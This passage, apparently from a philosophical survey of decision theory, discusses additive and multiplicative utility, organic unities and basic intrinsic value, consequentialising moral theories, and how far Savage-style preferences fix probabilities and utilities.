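To see why, let the price of the trip be a third attribute, and suppose the traveller's preferences are now strongly separable. If she has one night of each kind at full price, some discount exactly makes up for losing the sea night. She is indifferent between a single mountain night and a single sea night at any price, including the discounted one, so the same discount also makes up for losing the mountain night. By strong separability, the discount makes up for losing her only night of either kind, however many nights of the other kind she has.

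Two sea nights at the discount are then as good as two sea nights and one mountain night at full price. Those are as good as one sea night and two mountain nights at full price, which are as good as two mountain nights at the discount. So she is indifferent between two sea nights and two mountain nights, and the ranking in the table is impossible.

This argument can fail when some attributes don't satisfy solvability. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* gives an example with three attributes, only two of which satisfy solvability, where independence no longer implies the Thomsen condition.

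### What lotteries add

If we also know the agent's preferences over lotteries, two attributes are enough. Let (x0, y0) be a reference outcome with utility 0. If the attributes are additively independent, she is indifferent between an even chance of (x, y) or (x0, y0) and an even chance of (x, y0) or (x0, y), because each level of each attribute has the same probability in both lotteries. The lotteries therefore have equal expected utility, so u(x, y) = u(x, y0) + u(x0, y), a sum with one term for each attribute. Conversely, any utility function of this form makes the attributes additively independent.

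Bacchus and Grove draw on a more general theorem by Peter Fishburn, which still holds when some combinations of levels cannot occur. The sum then exists, but its terms may not be unique. For example, if each person's health level always matched their wealth level, the utility functions h + w and 2h would be equal for every possible outcome.

Lotteries also complicate the idea that the additive theorem measures how much an agent values something. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests using the theorem against economists who held that utilities are arbitrary so long as they respect the agent's ranking. If rational preferences are strongly separable, and we insist on an additive representation, then only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. But utilities derived from lotteries are also unique up to the unit and the zero point, and the two scales can differ. For the agent whose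 utility is health times wealth, the additive scale for health is its logarithm, while the lottery scale is health itself. Both scales are correct, the first as a measure of how she trades health against wealth and the second as a measure of how she gambles with her health.

### Measuring the balancing operation

Two attributes that are each utility independent of the other need not be additively independent. Their utilities then combine in a form that Keeney helped to develop:

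u(x, y) = a·f(x) + b·g(y) + k·a·b·f(x)·g(y)

Here f and g are the utility functions for the separate attributes, and f, g and u each run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The numbers a and b are the utilities of having the best level of one attribute and the worst of the other. The interaction constant k equals (1 − a − b)/(ab). The formula has only one such constant because, under utility independence, a change in wealth can only rescale or shift the utility function for health, and a change in health can only do the same to the one for wealth.

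In Bacchus and Grove's example, dividing the utilities by 5 gives health alone 0.4 and wealth alone 0.2. The person's choices between lotteries would reveal both numbers. From these, k = (1 − 0.6)/0.08 = 5. Because k is positive, the goods are complements. If k were negative, they would be substitutes, and if it were 0, the formula would be a plain sum. Whenever k is not 0, the formula is equivalent to a product, 1 + ku = (1 + kaf)(1 + kbg). For someone with both goods, this gives 6 = 3 × 2.

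So preferences can fix the balancing operation as well as the component values, if each component must be a utility function for lotteries over its own attribute. This requirement also rules out reading health times wealth as a sum of logarithms, because the logarithm of health would misrank some of the agent's gambles.

With more attributes, a single k is enough if every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest. According to Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974), n assumptions are enough to establish that a utility function over n attributes is multiplicative or additive. Each assumption involves either trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one. If only the individual attributes are utility independent of the rest, every pair and every larger group may need its own constant, so three attributes may need four constants.

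### Overlapping groups

Judging whether a group of attributes is independent is sometimes easier than judging each member. Keeney arranges attributes in a grid, with a column for each period and a row for each feature, such as cost or pollution. Suppose a city's ranking of this year's outcomes does not depend on what happens next year, and its ranking of pollution levels over both years does not depend on cost. The two groups overlap in this year's pollution.

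William Gorman proved in 1968 that, in such a case, preferential independence also holds for the union of the two groups, their overlap, what remains of each without the overlap, and those two remainders together. Keeney proved the same for utility independence. By Gorman's result, all combinations of this year's pollution, this year's cost and next year's pollution are preferentially independent, so the additive theorem applies to these three separate pieces.

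Gorman's theorem limits how far two groupings of the same attributes can conflict. One adviser might evaluate policies year by year, and another might evaluate total pollution first and total cost second. If the city's preferences are separable in both ways, the ranking must be additive in the four entries that both advisers are grouping, so neither has found a rival set of values. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, derive precise numerical representations for rankings that are separable by both rows and columns, even where some combinations of entries are impossible. If the groups do not overlap, the ranking need not be additive, and the operation combining them may be quite complicated.

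Bacchus and Grove also consider sums whose terms share attributes. A diner's utility might be f(wine, main course) + g(main course, dessert), because the wine and the dessert each have to suit the main course but don't have to suit each other. Her utility has this form exactly when she is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same probabilities for each pairing of wine and main course and for each pairing of main course and dessert.

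Her preferences constrain the terms much less here, because we can subtract any function of the main course from g and add it to f, whereas before we could move only constants. Her preferences do not determine how much of the roast's value belongs in the term with the wine and how much in the term with the pudding.

### One utility function, two sets of attributes

Even the ordinary uniqueness clause applies only after someone has chosen the attributes. Suppose a householder wants her bedroom and study at an ideal temperature, and her utility is U = −(x² + y²), where x and y are the numbers of degrees by which each room is too warm. This is additive in x and y. Now let s = (x + y)/√2, which measures how warm the house is overall, and d = (x − y)/√2, which measures how uneven its temperature is. Then s² + d² = x² + y², because the xy terms cancel, so U is also −(s² + d²), which is additive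 in s and d.

At (3,1), with the bedroom three degrees too warm and the study one degree too warm, the first formula gives −(9 + 1) = −10. Since s = 4/√2 and d = 2/√2, the second gives −(8 + 2) = −10. If she changes the temperatures to (2,2), her utility rises to −8. Under the first formula, she gains 5 in the bedroom and loses 3 in the study, while under the second, she gains 2 from reduced unevenness and loses nothing from warmth.

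Both pairs of attributes are additively independent and vary freely, and the uniqueness clause holds for each. The clause fixes the two terms in x and y, and likewise the two terms in s and d, up to changes of scale and constants, but it doesn't determine which pair of attributes to use.

A smooth function can be additive both in x and y and in s and d only if it is at most quadratic. Additivity in x and y means that the effect of a small change in x never depends on y, so the mixed second derivative is zero. For a sum f(s) + g(d), that derivative is half the difference between f″(s) and g″(d). Because s and d vary freely, it can be zero everywhere only if both second derivatives equal the same constant, which makes f and g at most quadratic. If the householder's discomfort grew with the fourth power of the error, it would be x⁴ + y⁴ = ½s⁴ + 3s²d² + ½d⁴. The middle term would prevent additivity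 in s and d, so her preferences among gambles would support the description by rooms.

But this rules out only one rival pair of attributes. Any utility function U is also the sum of two other attributes, the number of keys in the agent's pocket and U minus that number, and the additive theorem does not require attributes to be natural.

### Concerns

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains what the attributes should describe. It defines a "concern" as a proposition that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. Someone who ultimately wants only to be free from pain and to be admired has four concerns, one for each combination of having or lacking these two things, and does not mind how any of them comes about. Her utility function restricted to these concerns is her "intrinsic utility function", which *Separability*, a chapter from another version of the book, calls her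 value function.

The utility of anything less specific also depends on her beliefs. For example, she will be less averse to being in pain if she thinks people would admire her for it. Her value function contains only the part of her desires that does not change with her beliefs.

Without such a restriction, an additive utility function can include means among its terms. The collector who wants coins only because dealers will give her two stamps for each has a utility of 2c + s for c coins and s stamps. Coins and stamps are additively independent for her, and her preferences fix both terms up to a common scale factor and added constants. Schwarz would leave coins off the list because their worth to her depends on what she believes about the dealers, but an analyst who knew only her ranking of tonight's collections would have no reason to.

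In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz goes further and proposes additivity as a guide to what an agent ultimately values. He likes cycling and music but dislikes having both at once. He takes this to show that he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing, not that values sometimes fail to add up. Similarly, Kant reportedly held that happiness is good in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one, and Schwarz explains this by a further value, that people get what they deserve. He concludes that when value is not additive in the attributes on our list, we should revise the list. He chooses addition because it fits separability, which he regards as the real constraint. Another operation would work as well if we changed the scales of the components to match.

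The guide is less definite when lotteries are included. The textbook illustrates its four concerns with an agent whose utility is 5 if she is admired and free from pain, 1 if she is admired and in pain, 0 if she is neither admired nor in pain, and −5 if she is in pain and not admired. Her ranking is separable, because she always prefers less pain and more admiration. But freedom from pain adds 4 to her utility if she is admired and 5 if she is not, so her utility is not a sum of separate amounts for admiration and freedom from pain. If additivity has to hold for lotteries too, we should credit her with a third concern, such as not being in pain and ignored at the same time.

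After the list is revised, the theorem that made additivity attractive may no longer apply. Suppose someone likes an occasional glass of wine but not on consecutive days. The textbook suggests recording, for each day, whether she has wine and whether she had it the day before. Her preferences may then be additive across days, but the entries no longer vary freely, as the theorem requires, because Wednesday's entry can include wine the day before only if Tuesday's includes wine. The value of Tuesday's glass can be shifted between Tuesday's entry and Wednesday's, just as the value of the roast could be shifted between its pairings.

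A commenter on Schwarz's essay raised a related problem about desert. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values of the combined attribute may fall into two ranges with a gap between them. Solvability then fails, because no level of the attribute matches an outcome whose value lies in the gap. Schwarz agreed that this could happen but doubted it was a serious constraint, since further imaginary outcomes might fill the gap.

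Another problem is that too many lists satisfy additivity. The householder's preferences are additive whether we list the two rooms or list warmth and unevenness. They are also additive if we list only one value, which Schwarz allows as a last resort.

He also remarks that we could identify the propositions that settle everything by asking which worlds are equally good, without knowing what the agent ultimately values. But the householder is indifferent between having the bedroom three degrees too warm and the study one degree too warm, and the reverse. Sorting worlds by how good they are would put these two worlds in the same class, and the only attribute left would be her total discomfort. To separate them, we would already have to know that she cares about each room, or about warmth and evenness.

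## What is valued for its own sake: accounts from the theory of value

The householder's preferences fit two descriptions of what she cares about, but perhaps only one is true. Philosophers have argued about similar cases in the theory of value, which concerns what states of affairs are intrinsically good or evil. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, presents it as one of the two main branches of ethical theory. The other is the theory of the right, which concerns what actions are right or wrong.

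These philosophers usually ask what is good, not what some agent wants. Their arguments carry over to an agent whose utility for each outcome is how good that outcome is. If two accounts of the good assign the same total value to every outcome, they yield the same utility function for her, even if they differ on which things are valuable for their own sake.

### Organic unities and malicious pleasure

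In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. His first example was the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought very valuable, although neither consciousness nor the object has much value by itself. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (2015), Zimmerman concentrates on an example in which John is pleased at Mary's pain.

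Suppose John takes pleasure in Mary's pain. Her pain has a value of −10, and his pleasure would have a value of +3 if he took it in something harmless. Adding these gives −7, so his pleasure would make the situation better than if he had felt nothing. Many people think it makes the situation worse. On their view, the pain and the pleasure together might be worth −14.

On Moore's explanation, the pain is still worth −10 and the pleasure is still worth +3, but the whole they form has a further value of −7. He called the −7 the value of the thing "as a whole", and the total of −14 its value "on the whole". On a rival explanation, pleasure is good only if its object is suitable, and pleasure in someone's pain is itself worth −4. The total is again −14, but the whole has no further value.

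In 1998 Hurka called these the holistic and the conditionality interpretations of Moore's principle, and showed that they can always agree about overall value. To get from the holistic version to the conditional one, we add the whole's extra value to the pleasure's value (3 − 7 = −4). To get back, we subtract the pleasure's value elsewhere from its value here and assign the result to the whole (−4 − 3 = −7). The arithmetic also works if we leave the pleasure at +3 and say that pain is worth −17 when someone enjoys it.

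The two interpretations involve different ideas of intrinsic value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*, Moore needed organic unities because he thought a thing's non-instrumental value depends only on its intrinsic properties. On that view, the same pleasure is equally good wherever it occurs, so any difference its surroundings make must be a difference in the value of the whole that contains it.

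Hurka thought that one interpretation can still express a particular evaluative view better than the other, and that the better one varies from case to case. One of his cases was deserved pain. Someone might believe that a murderer ought to suffer and also that his suffering is regrettable, even when justice requires it. The holistic interpretation fits this view because it keeps the badness of the pain and adds a separate good. Someone who finds nothing to welcome in a torturer's enjoyment will prefer the conditional interpretation, which doesn't count the enjoyment as +3. These people differ in their attitudes to the parts of an outcome, which needn't affect how they rank whole outcomes.

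Defenders and critics of *Principia* have tried to settle the matter with more general principles. *Two kinds of holism about values* defines additivism as the view that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and invariabilism as the view that a part has the same value in every whole. Together they imply atomism, which would make John's pleasure an improvement. Moore rejects additivism, and the philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects invariabilism. The paper defends Moore's view, partly because letting a part's value vary posits more values than necessary, and partly because keeping it constant preserves a connection between values and reasons that Dancy accepts. But in *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Dancy uses a link between values and reasons to argue for the opposite conclusion. Any answer to this argument would have to come from facts about reasons, which the total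 values of outcomes don't include.

John's pleasure is not a means to anything in either interpretation. The interpretations divide the same total among component values in different ways, but they don't change which things are ends and which are means.

### Basic intrinsic value

The −7 may belong to a part we have overlooked. Zimmerman considers several candidates, including John's having an inappropriate emotion and the relation between his pleasure and its object. If we count one of these as a further part worth −7, the value of the whole is again the sum of the values of its parts. Schwarz similarly advises revising the list of attributes whenever value fails to be additive. The philosopher W. D. Ross objected that the way elements occur together is not another element. Zimmerman thinks this objection is reasonable for ordinary objects but less clearly so for states and events, since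 an instance of a relation might be part of a state.

Zimmerman himself proposes that John's being pleased, considered without regard to what pleases him, has no value at all, not even neutral value. We know too little about such a state to evaluate it, because it could be part of an innocent pleasure or a malicious one. He supports this with the common view that if something is good for its own sake, then it is fitting to favour it for its own sake. When John gloats over Mary's pain, Zimmerman can't see anything to celebrate. The more specific state, John's being pleased at Mary's pain, does have value. In our example it would be worth −4, and an innocent pleasure would be a different state worth +3. On this account, no state's value changes from one setting to another, and the whole needs no extra value.

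If very specific states can have value, however, we risk counting the same value several times. Suppose that John gloats while sitting down and smoking a cigar. The sitting and the cigar make no difference to the value, so "gloating", "gloating while sitting" and "gloating while sitting and smoking a cigar" should all be worth −4. On Zimmerman's account of parts, the most detailed of these states has the other two as parts. The values of those two parts add up to −8, though John has gloated only once.

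Gilbert Harman argued in 1967 that a theory of intrinsic value needs a notion of basic intrinsic value, and Warren Quinn and Fred Feldman adopted the idea. On this view, we add up only the basic values, and other states get their value from the basic states they contain. Zimmerman defines a state as having basic value if it has value and none of its smaller parts does. Gloating meets this definition because its part "being pleased" has no value, but gloating while sitting does not, because it contains gloating, which itself has value.

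He also applies the definition to a simple hedonism, on which the value of a pleasure is its duration multiplied by its intensity. "John is pleased" has no value on this theory because it leaves out both duration and intensity. "John is pleased for 10 units of time at intensity 5" has a basic value of 50. Adding that he is pleased at Mary's pain gives a state that is also worth 50, but this value is not basic, since the theory ignores the object of a pleasure.

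The definition does not pick out a single set of bearers of value. Zimmerman intends it to fit every theory of the good, from extremely atomistic ones, on which every state has value, to an extremely holistic one, on which only the entire world does. We have to know which states have value before we can use it to find the basic ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that whenever John's pleasure and Mary's pain both occur, he is pleased at her pain. At least three lists of bearers then give the right totals:

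| States that bear value | Pain only | Pleasure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain (−10), pleasure (+3), the two together (−7) | −10 | +3 | −10 + 3 − 7 = −14 |
| Pain (−10), innocent pleasure (+3), pleasure at pain (−4) | −10 | +3 | −10 − 4 = −14 |
| Pain without pleasure (−10), pleasure without pain (+3), pain with pleasure (−14) | −10 | +3 | −14 |

Once we choose one of these lists and give a value of 0 to the outcome with neither pain nor pleasure, the totals determine every number on it, but they don't determine which list to choose. Likewise, the additive theorem fixes the terms of a sum only after someone has chosen the attributes. Harman concluded that several theories of intrinsic value may account for the same judgments about what is desirable, and that choosing one of them would be arbitrary. Zimmerman would not find the choice arbitrary, because he thinks some attitudes to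 John's pleasure are fitting and others are not. That is a reason to prefer the second list to the first, but it doesn't come from the totals.

The definition is also too simple, as Zimmerman admits, because every state seems to have shorter states as parts. A pleasure worth 50 has two halves worth 25 each, so it isn't basic. Its halves aren't basic either if they have halves with value. Unless there is a shortest pleasure, no pleasure is basic. We could count by the minute or by the second, but every total would be the same either way. Perrine's *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman’s The Nature of Intrinsic Value* argues that Zimmerman's account of basic value, given one plausible assumption, leads to a contradiction, and sketches a replacement.

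### Ends whose value depends on something else

The distinction Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen defend between intrinsic value and value as an end owes much to Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983). She argues that philosophers have confused the contrast between ends and means, which is about how we value things, with the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which is about where their goodness comes from. Langton (2007) reports Korsgaard's view that failing to observe these distinctions has left moral philosophy in a mess.

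An activity can be valued for its own sake even if it is good only when it is pleasant. Whether its value depends on a condition is a separate question from whether it is valued as a means. Suppose a woman plays the violin in the evenings for its own sake, but would give it up if she stopped enjoying it. Her utility is 10 for an evening of enjoyable playing, 0 for joyless playing, and 2 for an equally enjoyable evening without the violin. Her neighbour plays only for the pleasure, so his utilities are 10, 0 and 10. If a drug could give them the same enjoyment without playing, he wouldn't mind which he had, while she would much rather play. Enjoyment is a condition of the value of playing for both of them, but only the neighbour treats playing as a means.

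Korsgaard's view also removes Yudkowsky's difficulty about his sister and the black hole. On her view, an end can have conditions, so he can want his sister to live for her own sake even though in some circumstances he would not want her to.

We could tell the violinist from her neighbour because their outcomes list playing and enjoyment separately. If the available outcomes always paired playing with enjoyment, the violinist and her neighbour would have the same utilities. Even a very detailed utility function leaves out where the value of an end comes from, which matters to Korsgaard. She contrasts Moore with Kant on whether some things are good as ends because people take an interest in them, and challenges Moore's position. The violinist's evening of music has a utility of 10 whether she thinks her playing is good because she cares about it or thinks she cares about it because it is good.

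In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan challenges the division into ends and means more directly. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen was once a means to a great good. That use is long over, but someone might still value the pen's survival for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. Kagan argues that if a thing's value as an end can depend on its usefulness, the traditional contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value is mistaken.

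The pen is a fairly easy case for someone who wants to distinguish ends from means. A curator who learned that Lincoln had signed with a different pen would lose interest in this one, so her interest depends on a belief. But the belief is about the pen's past. She doesn't want the pen for anything she expects it to bring about, and she wouldn't mind learning that it no longer writes.

A thing that is still in use is harder to classify. Suppose a cook treasures her old knife partly because it cuts well. She would throw it away if it became useless, which suggests she values it as a means, but she would also refuse to swap it for a new knife that cut equally well. Let cooking with any other good knife have a utility of 5, and cooking with her own knife, while it is still good, a utility of 7. Her knife then contributes 5 as a means to her cooking and another 2 for its own sake, and the 2 would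 disappear if the knife became useless. We can't sort her possessions into ends and means, because the knife is both, but we can distinguish the two ways she wants it and infer from her choices between knives how much each is worth to her.

*The pen, the dress, and the coat* (2016) disputes what philosophers have concluded from such examples. It argues that Kagan's pen, a dress of Lady Diana's (an example from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen), and a mink coat that Korsgaard discusses cannot have value as ends. This would matter a great deal to a theory of the good but less to a description of what someone wants, because a person can want a pen for its own sake whether or not it is worth wanting in that way.

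Philosophers also dispute whether the bearer of value is a thing, such as a dress, or the state in which it survives. A utility function applies only to outcomes, so it seems to fit the second view. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that such states, if they are valuable at all, get their value from the things involved in them. They suspect that philosophers who try to reduce the value of things to the value of states do so because they assume that the only proper responses to value are to prefer it or promote it. Someone might also cherish the dress or treat it with respect. If two people rank every outcome alike but only one of them cherishes the dress, the same utility function represents both.

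### What matters and how it weighs

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, extend their account of individual choice to moral theories. They start from a theory's verdicts about which options are permissible in each context. They then represent the theory by the properties that matter in each context and a weighing relation, ⊵, which compares sets of these properties. An option x is permissible in context K if its set of relevant properties, N(x,K), weighs at least as much as that of every available option y, written N(x,K) ⊵ N(y,K).

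For utilitarianism, the relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and more welfare outweighs less. Other theories need properties that depend on which other options are available. One such theory permits any option with at least 80% as much total welfare as every alternative, so an option with a welfare of 80 is permissible if the best alternative has 100, but not if it has 110.

Their main theorem is that a set of verdicts has a representation of this kind if and only if it meets the following condition. Suppose that option x is available and that, for each available alternative y, there is some situation in which an option with all of x's properties is permissible while an option with all of y's properties is available. Then x must be permissible here too. If we may use any properties we like, every set of verdicts meets this condition, because we can use properties such as "being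 option x in situation K".

Dietrich and List's theorem establishes that a representation exists, but they construct cases in which it isn't unique. They also show that the weighing relation in any given representation contains a unique smallest relation that yields the same verdicts with the same relevant properties. This smallest relation consists of the comparisons that the verdicts require. If x is permissible in a context where y is available, x's relevant properties in that context must weigh at least as much as y's. So once the relevant properties are specified, the verdicts determine part of how they are weighed.

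In one example, Alf is the father of Alfie and Bert is the father of Bertie. Each father ought to promote both children's welfare, but give his own child's twice the weight. If a and b are Alfie's and Bertie's levels of welfare, Alf should maximise 2a + b and Bert should maximise a + 2b. Given a choice between (3,1) and (1,4), Alf should choose (3,1), which scores 7 against 6, and Bert should choose (1,4), which scores 9 against 5.

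We could say that only the children's welfare matters, and that how much each child's welfare counts depends on who is choosing. (This requires a slightly more general framework, in which the weighing relation can vary.) We could also keep a single weighing relation and add the chooser's identity to the properties that matter. Or we could say that the welfare of the chooser's own child and the welfare of the other child both matter, weighed two to one. All these descriptions give the same verdicts, but they differ on whether being someone's father is part of what matters or only affects how much other things matter.

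On some theories, different things matter in different situations, for instance in different cultures. Dietrich and List prove that if such a theory has a representation at all, there is another theory with the same verdicts on which the same things matter in every situation. But those things may have to include facts about the situation as well as features of the options.

They can also turn a holistic theory into an atomistic one by redefining properties. In John's case, "pleasure at pain" would become a property with its own weight, and the weights could then be added. They regard many such redefinitions as artificial. They argue that if we restrict ourselves to properties that are natural or salient to human beings, some verdicts can come only from a holistic theory. The answer therefore depends on this restriction, as in the earlier attempts to find the simplest way of splitting health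 times wealth.

Dietrich and List compare moral theories that agree on every verdict to scientific theories that fit all the same observations, a problem they take from W. V. Quine. Some philosophers see scientific theories as tools for accommodating observations, and think the choice between such rivals matters little. Realists reply that at most one of the rivals can be true. Dietrich and List think that anyone who cares about moral reasons should take an attitude like the realist's, and want a representation of a moral theory to capture its reasons as well as its verdicts. But they don't offer a way to discover which reasons are the right ones.

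### Rewriting moral theories as maximising value

Consequentialists hold that an action is right if it has the best consequences available. To "consequentialise" another moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes on which the options that theory permits always have the best outcomes available. Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore hold that we can do this for every plausible moral theory, while Campbell Brown argues there are limits.

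Dietrich and List discuss a case from Bernard Williams in which an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine of them if a passer-by, Jim, kills the tenth. Jim should accept under a theory that requires everyone to minimise deaths, but refuse under one that strictly prohibits killing. To consequentialise the prohibition, we can rank outcomes from each agent's position. From Jim's position, the outcome in which he kills one person ranks below the one in which the captain kills ten. From the captain's position, the outcome in which the captain kills ten ranks at the bottom. Dreier and Portmore count a theory with such agent-relative rankings as consequentialist, but Dietrich and List do not, because whether an outcome includes "a killing by the chooser" depends on who is choosing.

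A rule of politeness taken from Amartya Sen creates a different difficulty. A polite guest never takes the largest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and the small are left, she must take the small one. No ranking of the three pieces gives both results, because the medium piece would have to tie with the small one in the first case and rank below it in the second.

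We can avoid this problem by describing each piece together with its menu, so that "the medium piece when the big one is available" and "the medium piece when it isn't" are different options. Dietrich and List prove that this works for any set of verdicts. Each new option occurs in only one situation, so we can rank the permissible ones above the others without contradiction. But the resulting ranking just repeats the verdicts, and we can't use it to judge a menu that isn't already on the list.

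We can redescribe the cake less drastically by assigning 0 to taking the largest piece on offer and 1 to taking any other piece. This gives the right answer for both menus and for menus we haven't considered. Schwarz similarly says that to model realistic preferences, we need to distinguish alternatives finely enough to include things people care about, such as whether taking a biscuit would be polite. Dietrich and List would still call the theory non-consequentialist, since being the largest piece on offer depends on the menu. But this description keeps what the guest cares about and assigns the numbers on that basis.

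Rewriting less obviously preserves what matters in Jim's case. Dreier thinks that little is at stake between moral theories with the same verdicts, so on his view we lose little by replacing a prohibition on killing with a ranking that always leads Jim to obey it. The ranking distinguishes killings by Jim from killings by other people, so deaths are not all that matters in it.

Portmore disagrees, although he also thinks that every plausible theory has a consequentialist equivalent. He holds that a moral theory has to specify what makes acts right, so two theories can differ even if they permit the same acts. Under the prohibition, Jim refuses because he would be killing an innocent person, whereas under the ranking he refuses because the outcome in which he hasn't killed anyone is better from his position. Dietrich and List add that calling one option better than another leaves open what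 makes it better.

A small change to the case supports Portmore. Suppose Jim could prevent himself from committing five murders next year by committing one today. If he valued killing as few people as possible, he ought to commit the murder today, but the prohibition still forbids it. We can make the ranking agree with the prohibition again by having it depend on the time as well as the agent, so that one killing by Jim today ranks as worse than five by Jim next year. But we only knew to make that change because we already knew what the prohibition forbids.

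A defender of consequentialising can accept this if she only wants a common format for comparing moral theories, but it is a problem for her if she also claims that someone who refuses to kill has been trying all along to bring about the best outcome.

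## How far preferences fix beliefs and outcomes

A ranking of outcomes can reproduce Jim's refusal, or the polite guest's choice of cake, only if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. The line between ends and means also depends on that description, and on what the agent believes. In the penicillin example, giving the drug is worth 0.9 to the brother because he values his sister's survival at 1 and thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving if she gets it. Someone watching him give it to her sees neither number. If his preferences determined both, an observer could work out how much of his interest in the drug comes from what he wants and how much from what he believes.

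### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. An act in his theory assigns an outcome to each state of the world, like a row of the table about living on a boat.

Savage measures an agent's beliefs by asking which event she would rather bet on to win a prize. If she would rather bet on rain than on dry weather to win the same holiday, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. This inference works only if the holiday is worth as much to her in rain as in dry weather.

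The theorem has six conditions. The agent's ranking of acts must be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some event, that shared outcome must not affect which act she prefers (the sure-thing principle, a relative of independence). Learning which state is actual must not change how she ranks outcomes (state neutrality). Her choice of which event to stake a prize on must not depend on what the prize is, and she must not be indifferent between all acts. Finally, the states must be divisible into events so small that changing an act's outcome in any one of them never reverses a strict preference.

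The first five conditions give a ranking of events by how likely the agent thinks they are, and the sixth ensures that exactly one probability function fits this ranking. Savage could then treat acts as lotteries and use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to derive a utility function, unique up to a positive affine transformation.

He also needed states that don't depend on what the agent does. "The sister lives" can't be a state in the penicillin example, because the brother thinks the drug makes her survival more likely. We would need a state like "her infection responds to penicillin". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that choosing suitable states requires already knowing some of the agent's beliefs, which the theorem was meant to reveal.

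### The same choices with different beliefs

Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend, and how much she enjoys each depends on the weather. If utilities may vary with the state in this way, at least two descriptions fit her choice:

| | Hot weekend | Cold weekend | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First description: probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Lemonade | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
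| Cocoa | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| **Second description: probability** | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Lemonade | 12 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Cocoa | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If u1 is her utility in hot weather and u2 is her utility in cold weather, the second description uses 2 × u1 and ⅔ × u2. The expected utilities don't change, because 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × ⅔ both equal 0.5. An act's expected utility depends only on the product of each state's probability and the utility of the outcome there. We can therefore choose any other probabilities, as long as every possible state gets a probability above zero, and rescale the utilities in each state to compensate.

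In the first description, she thinks hot and cold weather are equally likely. In the second, she expects cold weather but cares much more about having the right drink when it is hot. The descriptions differ in how strongly she wants things, but she has the same ends in both.

In an extreme case, they can disagree about that too. Suppose a father turns down every insurance policy and every bet that would pay his children if he died this year, however cheap. He may be certain that he will survive the year, or he may not care what happens to his children once he is dead. Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, and his theorem assigns null events a probability of zero. It would therefore represent the father as certain to survive, even if he in fact refuses because his children's welfare after his death isn't one of his ends.

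An obvious remedy is to put the weather into the outcomes, so that "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" have separate utilities. But Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that gives her lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. The more detail we add to make state neutrality plausible, the more of these nonsensical acts we create, and if we exclude them, her ranking covers too few acts for the theorem to apply. The philosopher James Dreier has argued that this problem is not very important.

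Savage also relies on constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of them yields a "miserable wet stroll" even in dry weather. Liu and Gaifman call this assumption highly counterintuitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, they obtained essentially Savage's result with only two constant acts. But for the resulting probabilities to be the agent's real beliefs, each of those two outcomes must still be worth the same to her in every state, because they are the prizes in her bets on events.

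In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that this problem remains even when an agent's preferences satisfy conditions like Savage's. Those preferences fix unique probabilities only once we choose which outcomes count as constant. In their example, the prizes are amounts of two currencies and the states are exchange rates.

Suppose a trader thinks a pound is equally likely to be worth one dollar or three, and values a dollar the same in either case. A bet that pays her a pound if the rate is low is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to her, and one that pays a pound if the rate is high is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If we assume instead that a pound is always worth the same to her, she appears to prefer the second bet because she thinks the high rate is three times as likely. Her probabilities are then 0.25 for the low rate and 0.75 for the high rate, and these fit all her choices between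 bets in either currency just as well.

We would normally decide whether dollars or pounds better measure what money is worth to someone by asking where she spends it. If she buys everything in New York, dollars are the better measure. But this explains the worth of money to her by what she wants it for, so we have to know something about her ends before we can infer her beliefs.

### Hypothetical weather

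Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, try to find a unique probability without assuming that any prize has the same value in every state. They add the preferences the agent would have if the states had certain stipulated probabilities, and require her actual preferences to be consistent with them. For example, we could ask which drink she would buy if she knew that the chance of hot weather was 1/4. On the first description, lemonade would then have an expected utility of 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.75 and cocoa 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5, so she would switch to cocoa. On the second description, she already thinks the chance is 1/4, so she would still buy lemonade.

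Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, point out that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of stipulated probabilities, and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer. They show that Karni and Schmeidler's 1981 system does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalizes the earlier result. The agent has two rankings, one of acts and one of lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome, such as cocoa on a cold weekend. Both rankings must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and agree about what she prefers within each state. The ranking of lotteries shows how much she wants lemonade in the heat compared with cocoa in the cold. Once we know that, her choices among acts reveal how likely she thinks hot weather is.

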